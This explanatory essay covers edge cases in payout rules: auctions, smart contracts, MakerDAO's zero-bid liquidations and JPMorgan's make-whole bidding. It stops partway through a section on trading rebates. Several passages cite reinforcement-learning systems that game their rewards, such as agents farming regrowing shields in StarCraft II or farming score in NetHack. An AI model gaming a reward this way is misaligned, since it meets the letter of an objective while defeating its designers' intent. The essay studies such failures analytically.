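# Boundary Cases in Payout and Reward Rules: Documented Failures and the Reviews That Catch Them

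## What is a boundary case in a payout rule?

A payout rule is a written rule that determines who pays or receives how much, given bids, trades, prices or balances. An auction's payout rule uses the bids to determine the winner and the amount owed. An exchange also has payout rules, which match buyers' orders with sellers' orders and add the exchange's fees and rebates. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together) that holds and moves funds by its own rules, so the same code calculates the payouts and makes them. Payout rules usually do what their designers wanted, but on a small set of unusual inputs, a rule that has worked well for years can pay the wrong party or pay far too much.

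A payout rule is a mathematical function that takes inputs from the participants and the market and returns a transfer for each participant, positive for money received and negative for money paid. The function does not include the designer's purpose, such as selling a licence to whoever values it most.

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of function, with scores in place of money. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning as a method in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In their example, a cleaning robot gains reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it. The formula that calculates these rewards is the reward function. Training pushes the robot's behaviour towards whatever raises its score, roughly as money influences a trader's behaviour.

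### A prize pot of 100

Suppose the organiser of a games evening puts up 100 dollars, which the players share in proportion to their points. If one player has p points and the others have q in total, that player receives 100 × p / (p + q) dollars.

On an ordinary evening, forty players collect 500 points between them. Each point is worth 20 cents, so a player with 25 points takes home 5 dollars, and anyone who plays better earns more.

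Then one evening only one player turns up and scores a single point. With p at 1 and q at 0, the formula pays out the whole 100 dollars, which is five hundred times the usual rate per point. The player also has no incentive to score again, because when q is 0 the formula pays 100 dollars for any p above zero.

On a third evening people come but nobody scores. Each player's share is 100 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. Suppose players could hold fractions of a point. If q is zero and p shrinks towards zero, the payout stays at 100. If p is zero and q shrinks, it stays at 0. If p and q stay equal as they shrink, it stays at 50. No single value extends the ordinary rule to this case, so the organiser has to decide separately what to do with the pot.

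If the organiser makes no decision, the result depends on the programming language. Many programs stop with an error. ABAP, the business language of the software company SAP, also raises an error when a program divides a nonzero number by zero, but it returns 0 for zero divided by zero, which is the calculation on the evening without points. *Division by Zero*, a page in SAP's programming guidelines, calls this behaviour "arbitrary" and tells programmers not to exploit it. Versions of Solidity, a language for smart contracts, before 0.4 returned zero for any division by zero and raised no error, according to *Division by Zero*, a note in the security guide of the blockchain company ConsenSys. An organiser using ABAP or one of those Solidity versions would see a column of zero payments, 100 dollars still in the account and no warning.

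Both odd evenings are boundary cases, which are inputs at or near the edge of what a rule accepts, where the rule behaves differently than it does in its ordinary range. The evening without points is also a degenerate input, which is formally valid but lacks normal content. A bid of zero and an empty answer to a test question are degenerate inputs too. Neither term implies damage, and nothing has gone wrong if the organiser doesn't mind letting the lone player keep the money.

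An unintended transfer is a payment or score that followed the rule as written, but that the operators (the people who run the rule) later reversed, publicly disowned or changed the rule to prevent. An optimiser is any person, firm, program or trained model that searches for the inputs that pay it most. An optimiser need not be malicious. The term includes a player who reads the rules and notices which evenings are quiet.

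### The recurring kinds of edge

The same few edges turn up in auctions, exchanges, smart contracts and machine learning, and the prize pot can illustrate all of them.

- Nobody else takes part. Many rules rely on rivals to set a price or to dilute a share, and the restraint goes when the rivals do. The lone player with one point is the plainest version.
- An amount is zero or empty, as on the evening without points.
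- A value leaves its expected range. Suppose the organiser adds penalties, so that points can fall below zero, and two players finish on 10 and −9. The total is 1. The formula awards the first player 1,000 dollars and bills the second for 900. The two transfers still add up to 100, so a bookkeeping check on the total would pass. Computers have a range of their own, too. Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of smart contract failures, explain that in Solidity before version 0.8.0 a balance at the largest number its type could hold went back to zero when a program added one. Later versions cancel the operation.
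- An amount is too small for the arithmetic. Solidity divides in whole numbers and rounds down, so that 5 / 2 gives 2, as ConsenSys' *Integer Division* warns. A program that works out 100 × 25 and then divides by 500 pays the player with 25 points 5 dollars. A program that divides 25 by 500 first gets 0, and pays nothing. On paper the two formulas are the same.
- One party stands on both sides. If points come from beating other players, one person who enters under two names can win as many matches as there is time for. The organiser had assumed that the loser would resist.
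- A sequence returns to its start. If a player earns a point for putting a coin on the table and loses none for picking it up, one coin is enough for the whole evening. Dharna and colleagues report a version of this from the video game StarCraft II, where learning programs earned reward for damaging shields that grew back, and let them grow back.

One case may combine several of these kinds. For example, rounding that takes a fraction of a cent from a full pot can take a large part of a nearly empty one.

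### What falls outside

Theft of a private key, the secret number that authorises payments from a blockchain account, doesn't require a flaw in a payout rule. Rezaei and colleagues made a similar distinction in their study, including only attacks that involved a weakness in a smart contract and excluding those that came down to stolen keys, human error or failed infrastructure. From 337 reported attacks, they selected 50 of the most severe, which took place between 2022 and early 2025 and caused combined losses of more than $1.09 billion. They traced 24% of these 50 attacks to flawed economic design and protocol logic, 24% to governance failures, 24% to outside dependencies and 28% to weaknesses in the code. A boundary case can arise in a contract's economics or in its arithmetic, so none of these shares is a count of boundary cases.

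Two of the incidents that Rezaei and colleagues describe differ in whether the payout rule was at fault. In March 2023 the lending service Euler Finance went from solvent to $197 million short in four minutes. Rezaei and colleagues found none of the usual coding errors. "The code executed exactly as intended", they write, and the flaw was in how the service was meant to treat loans in default. The payout rule did what its text required. Some months earlier, the Nomad bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, had lost $190 million. During an upgrade someone had called a set-up function with the wrong argument, which reset a trusted reference value to zero, and from then on the bridge treated every message as valid. Nomad is at best a borderline case, because the zero was in the check on whether a request was genuine and not in the formula for how much anyone should receive.

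*CyberChainBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can secure smart contracts, offers a practical way to sort such incidents. It classifies them by the smallest code change that would fix the problem. If the contract's own calculation is wrong, the incident is an accounting error. If the wrong people could call a privileged function, it is an access control failure. For the prize pot, the fix for an accounting error would be to rewrite the formula, while the fix for an access control failure would be to restrict who can edit the scoresheet. The benchmark has a separate category for price manipulation, where an attacker distorts a price and then profits from a contract that relies on it. This category overlaps with boundary cases because the price in a nearly empty pool is easy to distort.

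Plain fraud means giving a payout rule false inputs. If a player bribes the scorekeeper to write down 400 points, the rule still works as designed, but on a false score. Entering under two names is harder to classify. It is cheating if the rules forbid a second entry, and a valid though unattractive input if they don't address it.

Boundary cases are hardest to distinguish from cases where the measure is poor everywhere. The paper *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this distinction under Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In the regressional form, the measure is only loosely tied to the goal over its whole range. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get fairly good players but will predictably be disappointed in them. In the extremal form, the measure tracks the goal well over the ordinary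 range, but strong optimisation pushes past that range to where the connection fails. Boundary cases mostly belong to the extremal form.

A reward rule can also fail because it measures the goal poorly, which is different from a boundary case. In the dungeon game NetHack, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon, but programs in a 2021 competition trained on the game's score. Dharna and colleagues recount that many of the high scorers stayed on the early levels killing monsters and made no progress towards the goal. Killing monsters is ordinary play, and no input was near an edge, but the score was a weak stand-in for the goal. A designer can often repair a boundary case by adding one clause, such as carrying the pot over to next week if nobody scores, whereas a poor measure needs replacing.

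### Why launch exposes them

Before launch, designers mostly test a rule on the inputs they had in mind when they wrote it, but after launch other people choose the inputs. Designers do know about edge cases, and testing the values at the limits of a range is a standard technique.

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishes reliable software, which has to survive random errors and mistakes, from secure software, which has to survive an intelligent adversary who wants it to fail in the worst way at the worst time. He calls the first task programming Murphy's computer and the second "programming Satan's computer", a phrase Anderson coined with Roger Needham. An optimiser can have much the same effect as an adversary without being malicious, if the input with the highest payout happens to be one the rule handles wrongly.

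A simple calculation shows how much the two situations can differ. Suppose the organiser simulates 10,000 typical evenings and the lone player turns up in one of them. The overpayment that evening is about 100 dollars, which averages one cent an evening, and few organisers would redesign a prize over that amount. *Embedded Agency* discusses a bound that applies here. If the average error over a trusted set of typical inputs is c, and someone picks at random from only the best-scoring fraction f of them, the expected error is at most c / f, because in the worst case all of the error is in that fraction. With c at one cent and f at one in 10,000, the maximum is 100 dollars an evening. The bound holds only for someone confined to typical evenings, so it doesn't apply to a player who can persuade the others to stay at home.

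For the same reason, a rule can pass a trial with weak optimisers and fail with strong ones. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a Google DeepMind article on programs that meet the letter of an objective but miss its intended outcome. It notes that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong specification, while a poorer one would miss that solution and end up closer to what the designer wanted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends logging real measures of the task separately from the training reward, because the learner can optimise only the reward its designers implemented, not the one they had in mind.

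Auction theory also relies on assumptions that may not hold in practice. According to one theorem, a large class of auctions earns the seller the same revenue on average if, among other conditions, the buyers' valuations are independent. Holding an auction does not enforce that condition, and one person may be bidding under two names.

### Deciding what counts

A reader cannot tell from the formula alone whether a lone player was lucky or the rule was faulty. A transfer counts as unintended if the operators afterwards reversed the payment, patched the rule or publicly disowned the result. An outsider can usually check this from a cancelled trade, a software update or a public statement, without guessing what a designer was thinking.

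Other tests require information that is often missing. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) has a category called "distorted economic output", for contracts whose prices, fees or payouts depart from fair market conditions. This test does not depend on anyone's reaction, but it requires a fair price for comparison, and a market with one trader may not have one. For learning systems, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a formal definition from 2022, under which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. Applying this definition requires writing down the true reward, and a designer who could do that would probably have used it as the reward function.

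Judging by the operators' response is weak because it relies on hindsight. An edge that nobody has found yet doesn't count as a boundary case under this test, and neither does one whose operators noticed it and kept quiet, perhaps because they gained from it. Operators' interests can also affect their response. A venue that loses money on a strange trade has more reason to call it an error than one that collects a fee on it. Krakovna and colleagues concede a version of this problem for machine learning. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo at one end and a robot arm that flipped a block it should have stacked at the other, and say there is no objective way to tell the two types apart.

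Existing collections have the same bias. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that most catalogued examples were recorded after a system had already found the shortcut. It instead builds a small artificial task with a known gap between the reward and the goal, so that experimenters can measure the gap exactly. That works in a laboratory, but for live markets and contracts the operators' reaction is usually the best evidence available, even though it can lead to different classifications of identical payments. The lone player's 100 dollars would count as an unintended transfer if the organiser asked for it back, and as an ordinary prize otherwise.

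## What happens when an auction attracts too few real bids?

A seller holds an auction because bidders usually know more than the seller about what an item is worth. This only works if someone besides the winner also wants the item. With only one serious bidder, as with the prize pot with one player, the rule still produces a result, but the price can be almost nothing.

### How the second-price rule works

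In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed this rule in 1961. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, surveys the theory that developed around the rule.

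The rule appeals to economists because bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Suppose a licence is worth $80 to a bidder who doesn't know the highest rival bid. Raising the bid to $90 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $80 and $90, in which case the bidder wins but overpays. Lowering it to $70 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $70 and $80, in which case the bidder loses a licence it could have bought for less than $80. A bid of $80 is therefore never worse than any other, whatever the rivals bid. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, bidders have to bid below their true value and guess how far below is safe.

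Charging the winner the second-highest bid costs the seller little in a crowded sale, because the top two bids are usually close together. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, independently of the others. With n bidders, the average price is 100 × (n − 1) / (n + 1) dollars. The table compares this with the average revenue when the seller sets a reserve price of $50. With that reserve, the winner pays $50 if only one bid is above it, and the item stays unsold if every bid is below it.

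| Bidders | Average revenue, no reserve | Average revenue, $50 reserve | Chance of no sale with the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00 | $25.00 | 50% |
| 2 | $33.33 | $41.67 | 25% |
| 5 | $66.67 | $67.19 | 3% |
| 10 | $81.82 | $81.83 | 0.1% |

The reserve provides all of the revenue when there is one bidder but adds only about a cent when there are ten, so a designer who expects many bidders could reasonably leave it out. The table also shows that adding a second bidder raises revenue more than adding a reserve does, since two bidders without a reserve bring in $33.33 and one bidder with a reserve brings in $25. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that this holds quite generally when bidders are alike and their values are independent.

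### New Zealand's spectrum tenders

New Zealand used the second-price rule for some of the first market sales of radio spectrum. A 1989 law created property rights in radio frequencies but did not specify how to allocate them, according to *About spectrum auctions*, a history by Radio Spectrum Management, the government office that runs the sales. The government began with sealed tenders and set no reserve price.

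*Selling Spectrum Rights* (McMillan, 1994) brought the results to other economists' attention. One firm bid NZ$7 million for a licence and paid the second-highest bid, NZ$5,000. Another bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6. A university student bid NZ$1 for the television licence of a small city and paid nothing because no one else bid.

*Radio Frequency Tender 2*, Radio Spectrum Management's official list of prices paid, includes the NZ$5,000 licence, one of three nationwide licences for mobile telephony. Telecom, the country's main phone company, won it through a subsidiary called Write Or Wrong Ltd. Through another subsidiary, Telecom bid NZ$101.2 million for a second licence and paid NZ$11.2 million. The American company BellSouth bid NZ$85.6 million for the third and paid NZ$25.2 million. In all, the winners bid about NZ$194 million and paid about NZ$36 million, a little under a fifth. In the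 same tender, fourteen television frequencies at Queenstown sold for a total of NZ$6,542, three of them for NZ$52 each.

Telecom bid NZ$7 million knowing that it wouldn't have to pay that much. Under a first-price rule it would have bid less, and if it had guessed that nobody else was seriously interested, it might have offered little more than NZ$5,000. The NZ$6,995,000 difference between its bid and the price is therefore not a measure of what the government lost. The revenue equivalence theorem, mentioned in the previous section, implies that switching between the two payment rules need not change average revenue.

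The licence's later price is better evidence that NZ$5,000 was too low. The government tendered it again in 1993, and Radio Spectrum Management's *Tender 5 Results* records that Telecom Australia paid NZ$13 million for nearly the same band, 2,600 times the earlier price. Mobile telephony had grown by then, so the band may have been worth much less in 1990, but growth alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The official list attributes the second tender to court action and doesn't connect it with the price, so it isn't clear that the government was reversing a payout it regretted. The government's later use of reserve prices is a better sign that it considered the original rule faulty.

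A sale can attract many bids and still have only one or two that matter, so thin competition can be hard to spot in advance. In November 1990 the government published every bid it had received for another set of frequencies, around 2.3 GHz. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) lists sixteen bids on one lot, from $307,700 to $0, and marks all of them valid. Half were for $55 or less. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Bids and Regulations* (1990) lists nineteen bidders for the last lot of the sale. Telecom bid $500,000, a group led by Multi Band Television bid $101,000, and the next bid was $1,122. Three bidders offered $0.

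The Gazette notices list bids but not prices, so they don't show what the winners paid. The bids do show how much one participant can matter. If Multi Band's group had stayed away from the last lot, there would still have been eighteen valid bids, but the second-highest would have dropped from $101,000 to $1,122. Several people entered the same small amount on both lots, perhaps for a slim chance of winning. Someone who only counted the bids would have concluded that competition was healthy.

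### Australia and the bids that cost nothing to withdraw

In 1993 the Australian government sold two satellite television licences by sealed bid, with each winner to pay what it had bid. Two little-known companies, Hi Vision and Ucom, won with bids of A$212 million and A$177 million. The government hadn't required deposits, and it soon emerged that the winners didn't intend to pay.

When a winner withdrew, the licence passed to the next-highest bid. The winners had entered many bids at different levels, so the next-highest bid was often their own. They could withdraw one bid after another at no cost until the price had fallen a long way. McAfee's lecture slides, *Auction Design for the Real World*, draw on McMillan and give final prices of A$117 million and A$77 million for the two licences. The total, A$194 million, was about half of the A$389 million originally bid.

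The bidders had in effect turned a first-price auction into something close to a second-price one. A bidder with a long series of bids, each of which can be withdrawn without penalty, can keep withdrawing the highest until the next one down would lose to a rival, and so pays slightly more than the best rival bid. The bidders also had a free option on the licence, because they could learn the other bids and look for finance before deciding whether they wanted it, while the government had to wait.

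According to McAfee, the auction lacked a withdrawal penalty. A deposit can serve as one if it is large enough. A 5% deposit on the A$212 million bid would have been A$10.6 million, too little to deter a bidder who could save A$95 million by withdrawing. The US Federal Communications Commission, which began its own spectrum auctions in 1994, charges a bidder who withdraws a winning bid the difference if the licence later sells for less. Under that rule, the bidder would have saved nothing by dropping from A$212 million to A$117 million.

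Deposits can also reduce competition, since small firms may struggle to raise the money. In New Zealand's 2.3 GHz tender, even a modest deposit would probably have removed most of the $5 and $55 bids. Losing those bids would not have lowered the price, and the seller would have seen more easily how few serious bidders there were.

### Turkey and a reserve price chosen by a bidder

In 2000 the Turkish government auctioned two mobile phone licences, one after the other. To avoid having to estimate a value for the second licence, it set the reserve price at what the first had sold for. This seems sensible if the two licences are worth the same.

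Paul Klemperer (2002) uses this sale as an example of a loophole in auction rules. One firm bid far more for the first licence than it would have been worth if a rival held the second. That bid became the reserve price for the second licence. No rival was willing to match it, so the second licence stayed unsold and the winner kept a competitor out of the market.

Suppose a licence is worth $60 to its holder if both licences are in use, and $140 if only one is. The two licences could bring in up to $120 if sold without a linked reserve. With the linked reserve, any price above $60 for the first licence leaves the second without a buyer, because a firm that bought it would have to share the market. A bidder can therefore offer $61 for a licence worth $140. If several firms understand the rule, they will bid the price up, possibly to $140. The government may then collect more than it would have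 from two ordinary sales, but phone users would still have one fewer operator to choose from.

The winner, a consortium of İş Bank and Telecom Italia, offered about $2.5 billion, so the Turkish treasury did not obviously lose money. The winner also didn't keep its advantage for long, because the state phone company, Türk Telekom, received its own licence and opened a network in 2001. But the government had set out to sell two licences and sold only one, because the reserve price, the usual remedy for thin competition, had driven the other bidders away. The flaw was letting a bidder in the first sale set the reserve price for the second.

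Klemperer argues more generally that "good auction design is mostly good elementary economics". He prioritises attracting entrants and preventing collusion and predatory behaviour, and considers most of the theoretical literature secondary in practice. The cases so far largely support him. In New Zealand, Australia and Turkey, the bidding formula worked as described, and the problems came from who entered, what their bids committed them to, and what they could do to keep other bidders out.

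### MakerDAO's zero-bid auctions

MakerDAO is a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. It issues DAI, a token intended to stay worth one US dollar. Borrowers lock up ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and receive newly created DAI in return. In March 2020 the ether had to be worth at least 150% of the debt. If it fell below that level, the smart contract could seize the ether and auction it for DAI to recover the debt and a 13% penalty.

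For example, a borrower might lock up 10 ETH, worth $200 each, and borrow 1,300 DAI. If ether falls to $190, the collateral is worth $1,900, or 146% of the debt, and the contract auctions it. The debt and penalty come to 1,469 DAI. Bidders first compete by offering more DAI for all 10 ETH. Once someone offers the full 1,469, they compete by accepting less ether for that sum. With plenty of bidders, the winner gets about 7.7 ETH and the borrower gets the other 2.3 back.

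If the only bid is zero, the winner takes all 10 ETH and pays nothing. The borrower keeps the 1,300 DAI but loses the 2.3 ETH that should have come back. MakerDAO is left with 1,300 DAI in circulation and no ether backing them. A zero bid could win because the contract had no minimum price. The second-price rule was not involved, since winners in these auctions paid their own bids.

On 12 March 2020, as markets fell around the world at the start of the pandemic, ether lost more than a third of its value within a day. *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, by the blockchain data company Glassnode, reports that MakerDAO's price feed lagged behind the market, then fell by over 20% in a single update, which pushed many loans below the threshold at once. Ethereum was badly congested at the time. Users compete for the limited room in each block of transactions by offering fees. Many bids didn't get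 through, and some bidders who paid high fees won their auctions with bids of zero DAI.

Bids of zero won 1,462 of the 3,994 liquidation auctions, more than a third. The winners received about $8.3 million of ether, or roughly $5,700 per auction. Glassnode estimated that over $4.5 million of DAI was left unbacked. Most of the remaining loss fell on borrowers, who would have got some of their ether back from a competitive auction.

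In the table of average revenues, the number of bidders didn't depend on the item's value, but in MakerDAO's auctions it fell with the price of ether. The price drop triggered liquidations and a rush to trade that congested the network. Bidders also needed DAI, which became scarce because so many people wanted it to pay off their loans. MakerDAO therefore had the most ether to sell when the fewest bidders could reach its auctions. A test on ordinary days, with a few liquidations and a quiet network, would have missed this.

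The auctions' short time limit made things worse, because each auction closed after ten minutes without a higher bid. MakerDAO's token holders, who vote on its settings, had shortened this period. There was a reasonable argument for doing so, since bidders' money is tied up while an auction runs, and in a falling market they will offer less if they have to wait hours for the ether. But ten minutes is enough only if bids can reach the blockchain in that time. A longer period would have given bidders time to notice the zero bids and raise their fees.

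The token holders lengthened the period to six hours within days. To cover the shortfall, MakerDAO created and sold new MKR, the voting token, which diluted the existing holders. By the test used here these were unintended transfers, since the operators changed the rule to prevent more of them, but they didn't reverse the transfers. A borrower brought a class action claiming that the organisations behind MakerDAO had misrepresented the risk, because borrowers had expected to lose a 13% penalty and instead lost all their collateral. In September 2020 the token holders voted against compensation. They had an obvious interest in the result, as they had already paid for the missing DAI through dilution and any compensation would probably have come at their expense too.

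MakerDAO replaced the auctions in 2021. Under the new design, the price starts above the market price and falls until somebody accepts it. Buyers can take part of a lot and settle at once, so their money isn't tied up while others bid. If the price falls too far or too much time passes, the auction stops and somebody has to restart it at a new price. If nobody buys, the ether stays unsold, whereas under the old design the first bidder could get it for nothing. The ether may keep losing value while it waits to be sold. The starting price also depends on the price feed, so an error in the feed makes the starting price wrong. Other lending services sell collateral at a set discount instead of taking bids.

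### Was the congestion deliberate?

Panic alone can explain much of what happened on 12 March. People rushing to sell ether, add collateral or repay loans all needed space in the same blocks. Several of the programs that normally bid in MakerDAO's auctions hadn't been set up to raise their fees far enough. On this account, the people who bid zero were those whose software still worked, and they noticed that nobody was bidding against them.

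Blocknative, a company that monitors transactions waiting to enter the blockchain, argued in July 2020 that the pattern of transactions was also consistent with somebody interfering with the queue to keep other bidders out. It had recorded automated accounts repeatedly sending the same transactions with slight changes, in quantities that clogged the queue. It also found an unusual number of stuck transactions.

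Bidding software can also produce a similar pattern during a panic. A program that resends its transaction whenever it fails to get through will flood the queue, even if nobody meant to block other bidders. Evidence that the accounts flooding the queue belonged to the zero bidders would strengthen the case for manipulation, though the zero bidders might only have been trying to get their own bids in. Blocknative's records describe the congestion but don't establish anyone's purpose, and I think accident remains the simpler explanation.

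The right repair depends on whether the congestion was accidental or deliberate. If it was accidental, longer auctions and better bidding software would help a lot. If a bidder caused it to limit how many rivals took part, that bidder could try again whenever the likely gain exceeded the cost of filling the queue. A minimum price helps in both cases because it limits what a lone bidder can gain.

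### Was a reserve price all that was missing?

Defenders of the second-price rule can point out that it did much of what New Zealand wanted. Martin Cave, an economist who has written on the history of spectrum auctions, notes that it led to unexpectedly low prices in some bands with little competition "but was otherwise considered a success". MakerDAO's auctions also support this defence, because winners there paid their own bids and still got ether for nothing. In 1996 New Zealand moved to ascending auctions, in which the price rises until the last rival drops out. The problem remains in that format, because a bidder without rivals pays the opening price.

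The defence is weaker on how New Zealand organised the sale. *Putting auction theory to work* (Milgrom, 2003) discusses seven nationwide television licences that were close substitutes. Bidders had to submit a separate sealed bid for each licence. A firm that wanted only one could bid on one and perhaps miss a cheaper one, or bid on several and perhaps win too many. The second-highest bids ranged from NZ$100,000 to NZ$401,000 for these similar licences. A reserve would have raised the lowest prices, but it wouldn't have helped bidders spread their bids sensibly across the licences. Ascending auctions that sell all the lots at the same time do help with that, because bidders can switch between lots as prices change. Laboratory trials with paid participants can reveal such problems before a sale.

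A reserve also has to be high enough to protect the seller when there are few bidders. New Zealand was setting reserves by July 2000, and Radio Spectrum Management's *Auction 3, Management rights and spectrum licences* shows a reserve of NZ$10,000 on a lot that Vodafone won for NZ$4,000,002. Competition produced that price, and with only one bidder the lot could have gone for NZ$10,000. The same reserve in 1990 would have raised the price of Telecom's licence only from NZ$5,000 to NZ$10,000.

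A reserve price that is too high also causes problems. An article in the communications policy journal Intermedia argues that excessive reserves leave spectrum unsold, and that the loss is permanent because the time it sits idle can't be recovered. In the simple example with values between $0 and $100, a reserve of $50 earns the most from a lone bidder but fails to sell half the time. A reserve of $10 fails only a tenth of the time and still earns $9 on average. A seller who mainly wants to avoid absurd prices can therefore set a fairly low reserve, but one who wants the most revenue has to accept more failed sales and needs a decent estimate of what bidders will pay.

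New Zealand's 2013 sale of the 700 MHz band shows how hard that estimate can be. The government offered nine lots and allowed each bidder at most three in the main phase. It used a clock auction, in which the price would rise only while bidders wanted more lots than were available. Only three companies took part, so they could not ask for more than nine lots in total, and the price could not rise above its opening level. Telecom and Vodafone took three lots each and 2degrees took two, all at NZ$22 million a lot, according to Critical Comms' *New Zealand 700 MHz auction leaves one lot unsold* (2013).

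2degrees declined to buy the ninth lot for NZ$22 million, so the price looked too high. It was the only company still allowed to buy, because Telecom and Vodafone had reached their limit. The government then held a further round for the lot. Less than three months later, Computerworld's *Telecom wins final lot of radio spectrum* (2014) reported that Telecom had outbid Vodafone with an offer of NZ$83 million. The opening price had been far below what those two companies were willing to pay.

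## How can a compensation or rebate rule make a losing trade profitable?

Wholesale electricity is also sold by auction, and in much of the United States an independent grid operator runs an auction for every hour of the day. The operator accepts the cheapest offers from power plants until it has enough to meet demand, then pays every accepted plant the price of the last unit it needed. Some plants would lose money at that price, so the operator makes a second payment to cover their loss. A seller that can count on this payment and influence its size may earn more by selling at a loss and collecting the payment than by avoiding the loss.

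### Why a grid operator guarantees a plant its bid

A gas plant has to start up before it can produce power, and while it runs it has to stay above a minimum output. The grid operator decides a day ahead which plants will run, and it may need one for a few busy hours even though the market price won't cover the plant's costs. Without a guarantee against that loss, the owner would have reason to pad its bids or stay out of the market. A make-whole payment provides the guarantee by topping up the plant's market revenue to the amount it bid.

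The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates these markets, and its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) contains a simple example. If a plant bids $50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the operator commits it, and the market price is $30, the operator pays the plant another $20 per MWh. The guarantee also covers the plant's minimum output, which the owner prices as a bundle. If the owner asks $5,000 for 50 MWh, or $100 per MWh, the top-up at the same market price is $70 per MWh.

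The guarantee depends on the owner's bid, which can be well above what the plant spends. In California, an owner could bid up to twice the estimated cost of running at minimum output. Some allowance makes sense because estimates can be wrong, but a plant that the operator commits at the maximum bid can recover twice its minimum running costs, however low the market price is.

### JPMorgan's bids in California

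JPMorgan's energy trading company acquired the rights to several old gas plants in southern California when the bank bought Bear Stearns in 2008. The plants dated from the 1950s and 1960s, and running them usually cost more than the market price of electricity, which averaged $30 to $35 per MWh. In January 2010 the company also took over two units at Huntington Beach, partly to gain experience of the market. The grid operator, California ISO, seldom picked them to run, and they lost money for eight months.

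In September 2010 the company began pricing a unit's minimum output of 91 megawatts (MW) at about $90 per MWh, the most the rules allowed. It priced the energy above the minimum at −$30 per MWh, the lowest price allowed, in effect offering to pay the grid to take it.

A price of $90 would normally have kept the units idle, but the negative price lowered the average. A unit could produce about 225 MW, so its average offer price for an hour at full output was roughly (91 × 90 − 134 × 30) / 225, or $19 per MWh. That was well below the market price, so the operator's software often accepted the offer.

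If the unit had then run at full output at a market price of $32, it would have earned about $7,200 an hour against a total bid of about $4,200, leaving little to top up. Instead, the company offered on the day itself to buy back the energy above the minimum, at slightly more than the market price it expected. The operator often accepted, and the unit ran at its minimum.

This reduced one factor in the make-whole formula to zero. The factor measured how much energy the plant produced out of what was sold above its minimum output, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. At zero, the −$30 bids largely stopped reducing the guaranteed payment. The company could also keep its market revenue for the minimum output while collecting the full $90 price for the same energy.

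FERC published one unit's figures for 22 September 2010. The table shows them beside the totals for both Huntington Beach units from 8 September 2010 to 10 March 2011. Neither column deducts the rent the company owed for the plants.

| | One unit, 22 September 2010 | Both units, six months |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue, after buying energy back | $71,962 | $21.9 million |
| Gas and operating costs | $106,567 | $29.5 million |
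| Result at market prices | −$34,605 | −$7.6 million |
| Make-whole payments | $159,987 | $34.6 million |
| Profit | $125,382 | $27.0 million |

A payment of $34,605 would have covered the unit's operating loss that day. The company received more than four and a half times that amount, and the ratio over the six months was about the same.

In October 2010 the traders sent executives a "blue sky" estimate that similar bids across the company's Californian plants might earn between $1.5 billion and $2 billion in profit through 2018, after rent and operating costs. Without any revenue, the company would still have owed more than $1.5 billion in rent and other fixed costs, so it had a strong incentive to make the plants profitable.

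### Five rule changes and a settlement

California ISO noticed the bids in January 2011, and in March it asked FERC to approve a change to its tariff, the market's rulebook. The company found other ways to collect payments above market prices. FERC eventually investigated twelve strategies in California and the Midwest, ten of which the company had begun while an investigation was under way. The company's bidding led the two grid operators to file five tariff changes, all of which FERC approved. In four of the filings, the operators asked for the change to apply from the day they filed because they expected further abuse while FERC considered the request.

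One of the later strategies took advantage of California ISO's software evaluating bids one day at a time. A plant running at high output at midnight needs time to slow down, so the company bid low for the end of one day and $999 per MWh for the first two hours of the next. California ISO had to take the energy while the plant slowed, and paid $999 per MWh when the market price was about $12.

Two attempts in the Midwest relied on bids that made sense only if make-whole payments followed, and both failed. One would have brought in about $2.5 million in payments for $123,000 of gas, but a member of the grid operator's staff overrode the software. In the other, the software scheduled the plant for expensive hours but blocked the make-whole payment, and the company lost $139,000 in a day.

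In July 2013 the company agreed to pay $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in returned profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations.

The operator also recovered money through a separate recalculation that didn't depend on intent. In June 2013 FERC let California ISO reclaim about $52 million from generators that the faulty formula had overpaid. JPMorgan had objected that the formula was consistent with the tariff, according to the Troutman Energy Report, but FERC rejected the argument. California ISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) puts JPMorgan's share of the overpayments at about $35 million. JPMorgan dropped its challenge to the recalculation as part of the settlement.

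The recalculation went back to April 2009, when California ISO first used the formula. The overpayments totaled an estimated $16.7 million over the first sixteen months, or about $1 million a month, and $35.3 million from August 2010 to late March 2011, or about $4.5 million a month. California ISO had been overpaying under the formula for more than a year before JPMorgan's new bids, but at a lower rate that was easier to miss.

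### Trading with oneself for a rebate

When a rule pays for trading volume, a person who takes both sides of a trade can profit whenever the payment exceeds the costs.

Many options exchanges pay a rebate to a trader whose order waits to be filled, because waiting orders give other people something to trade against. They charge a fee to the trader who fills that order. The fee is usually slightly larger than the rebate, so anyone who trades with themselves loses the difference.

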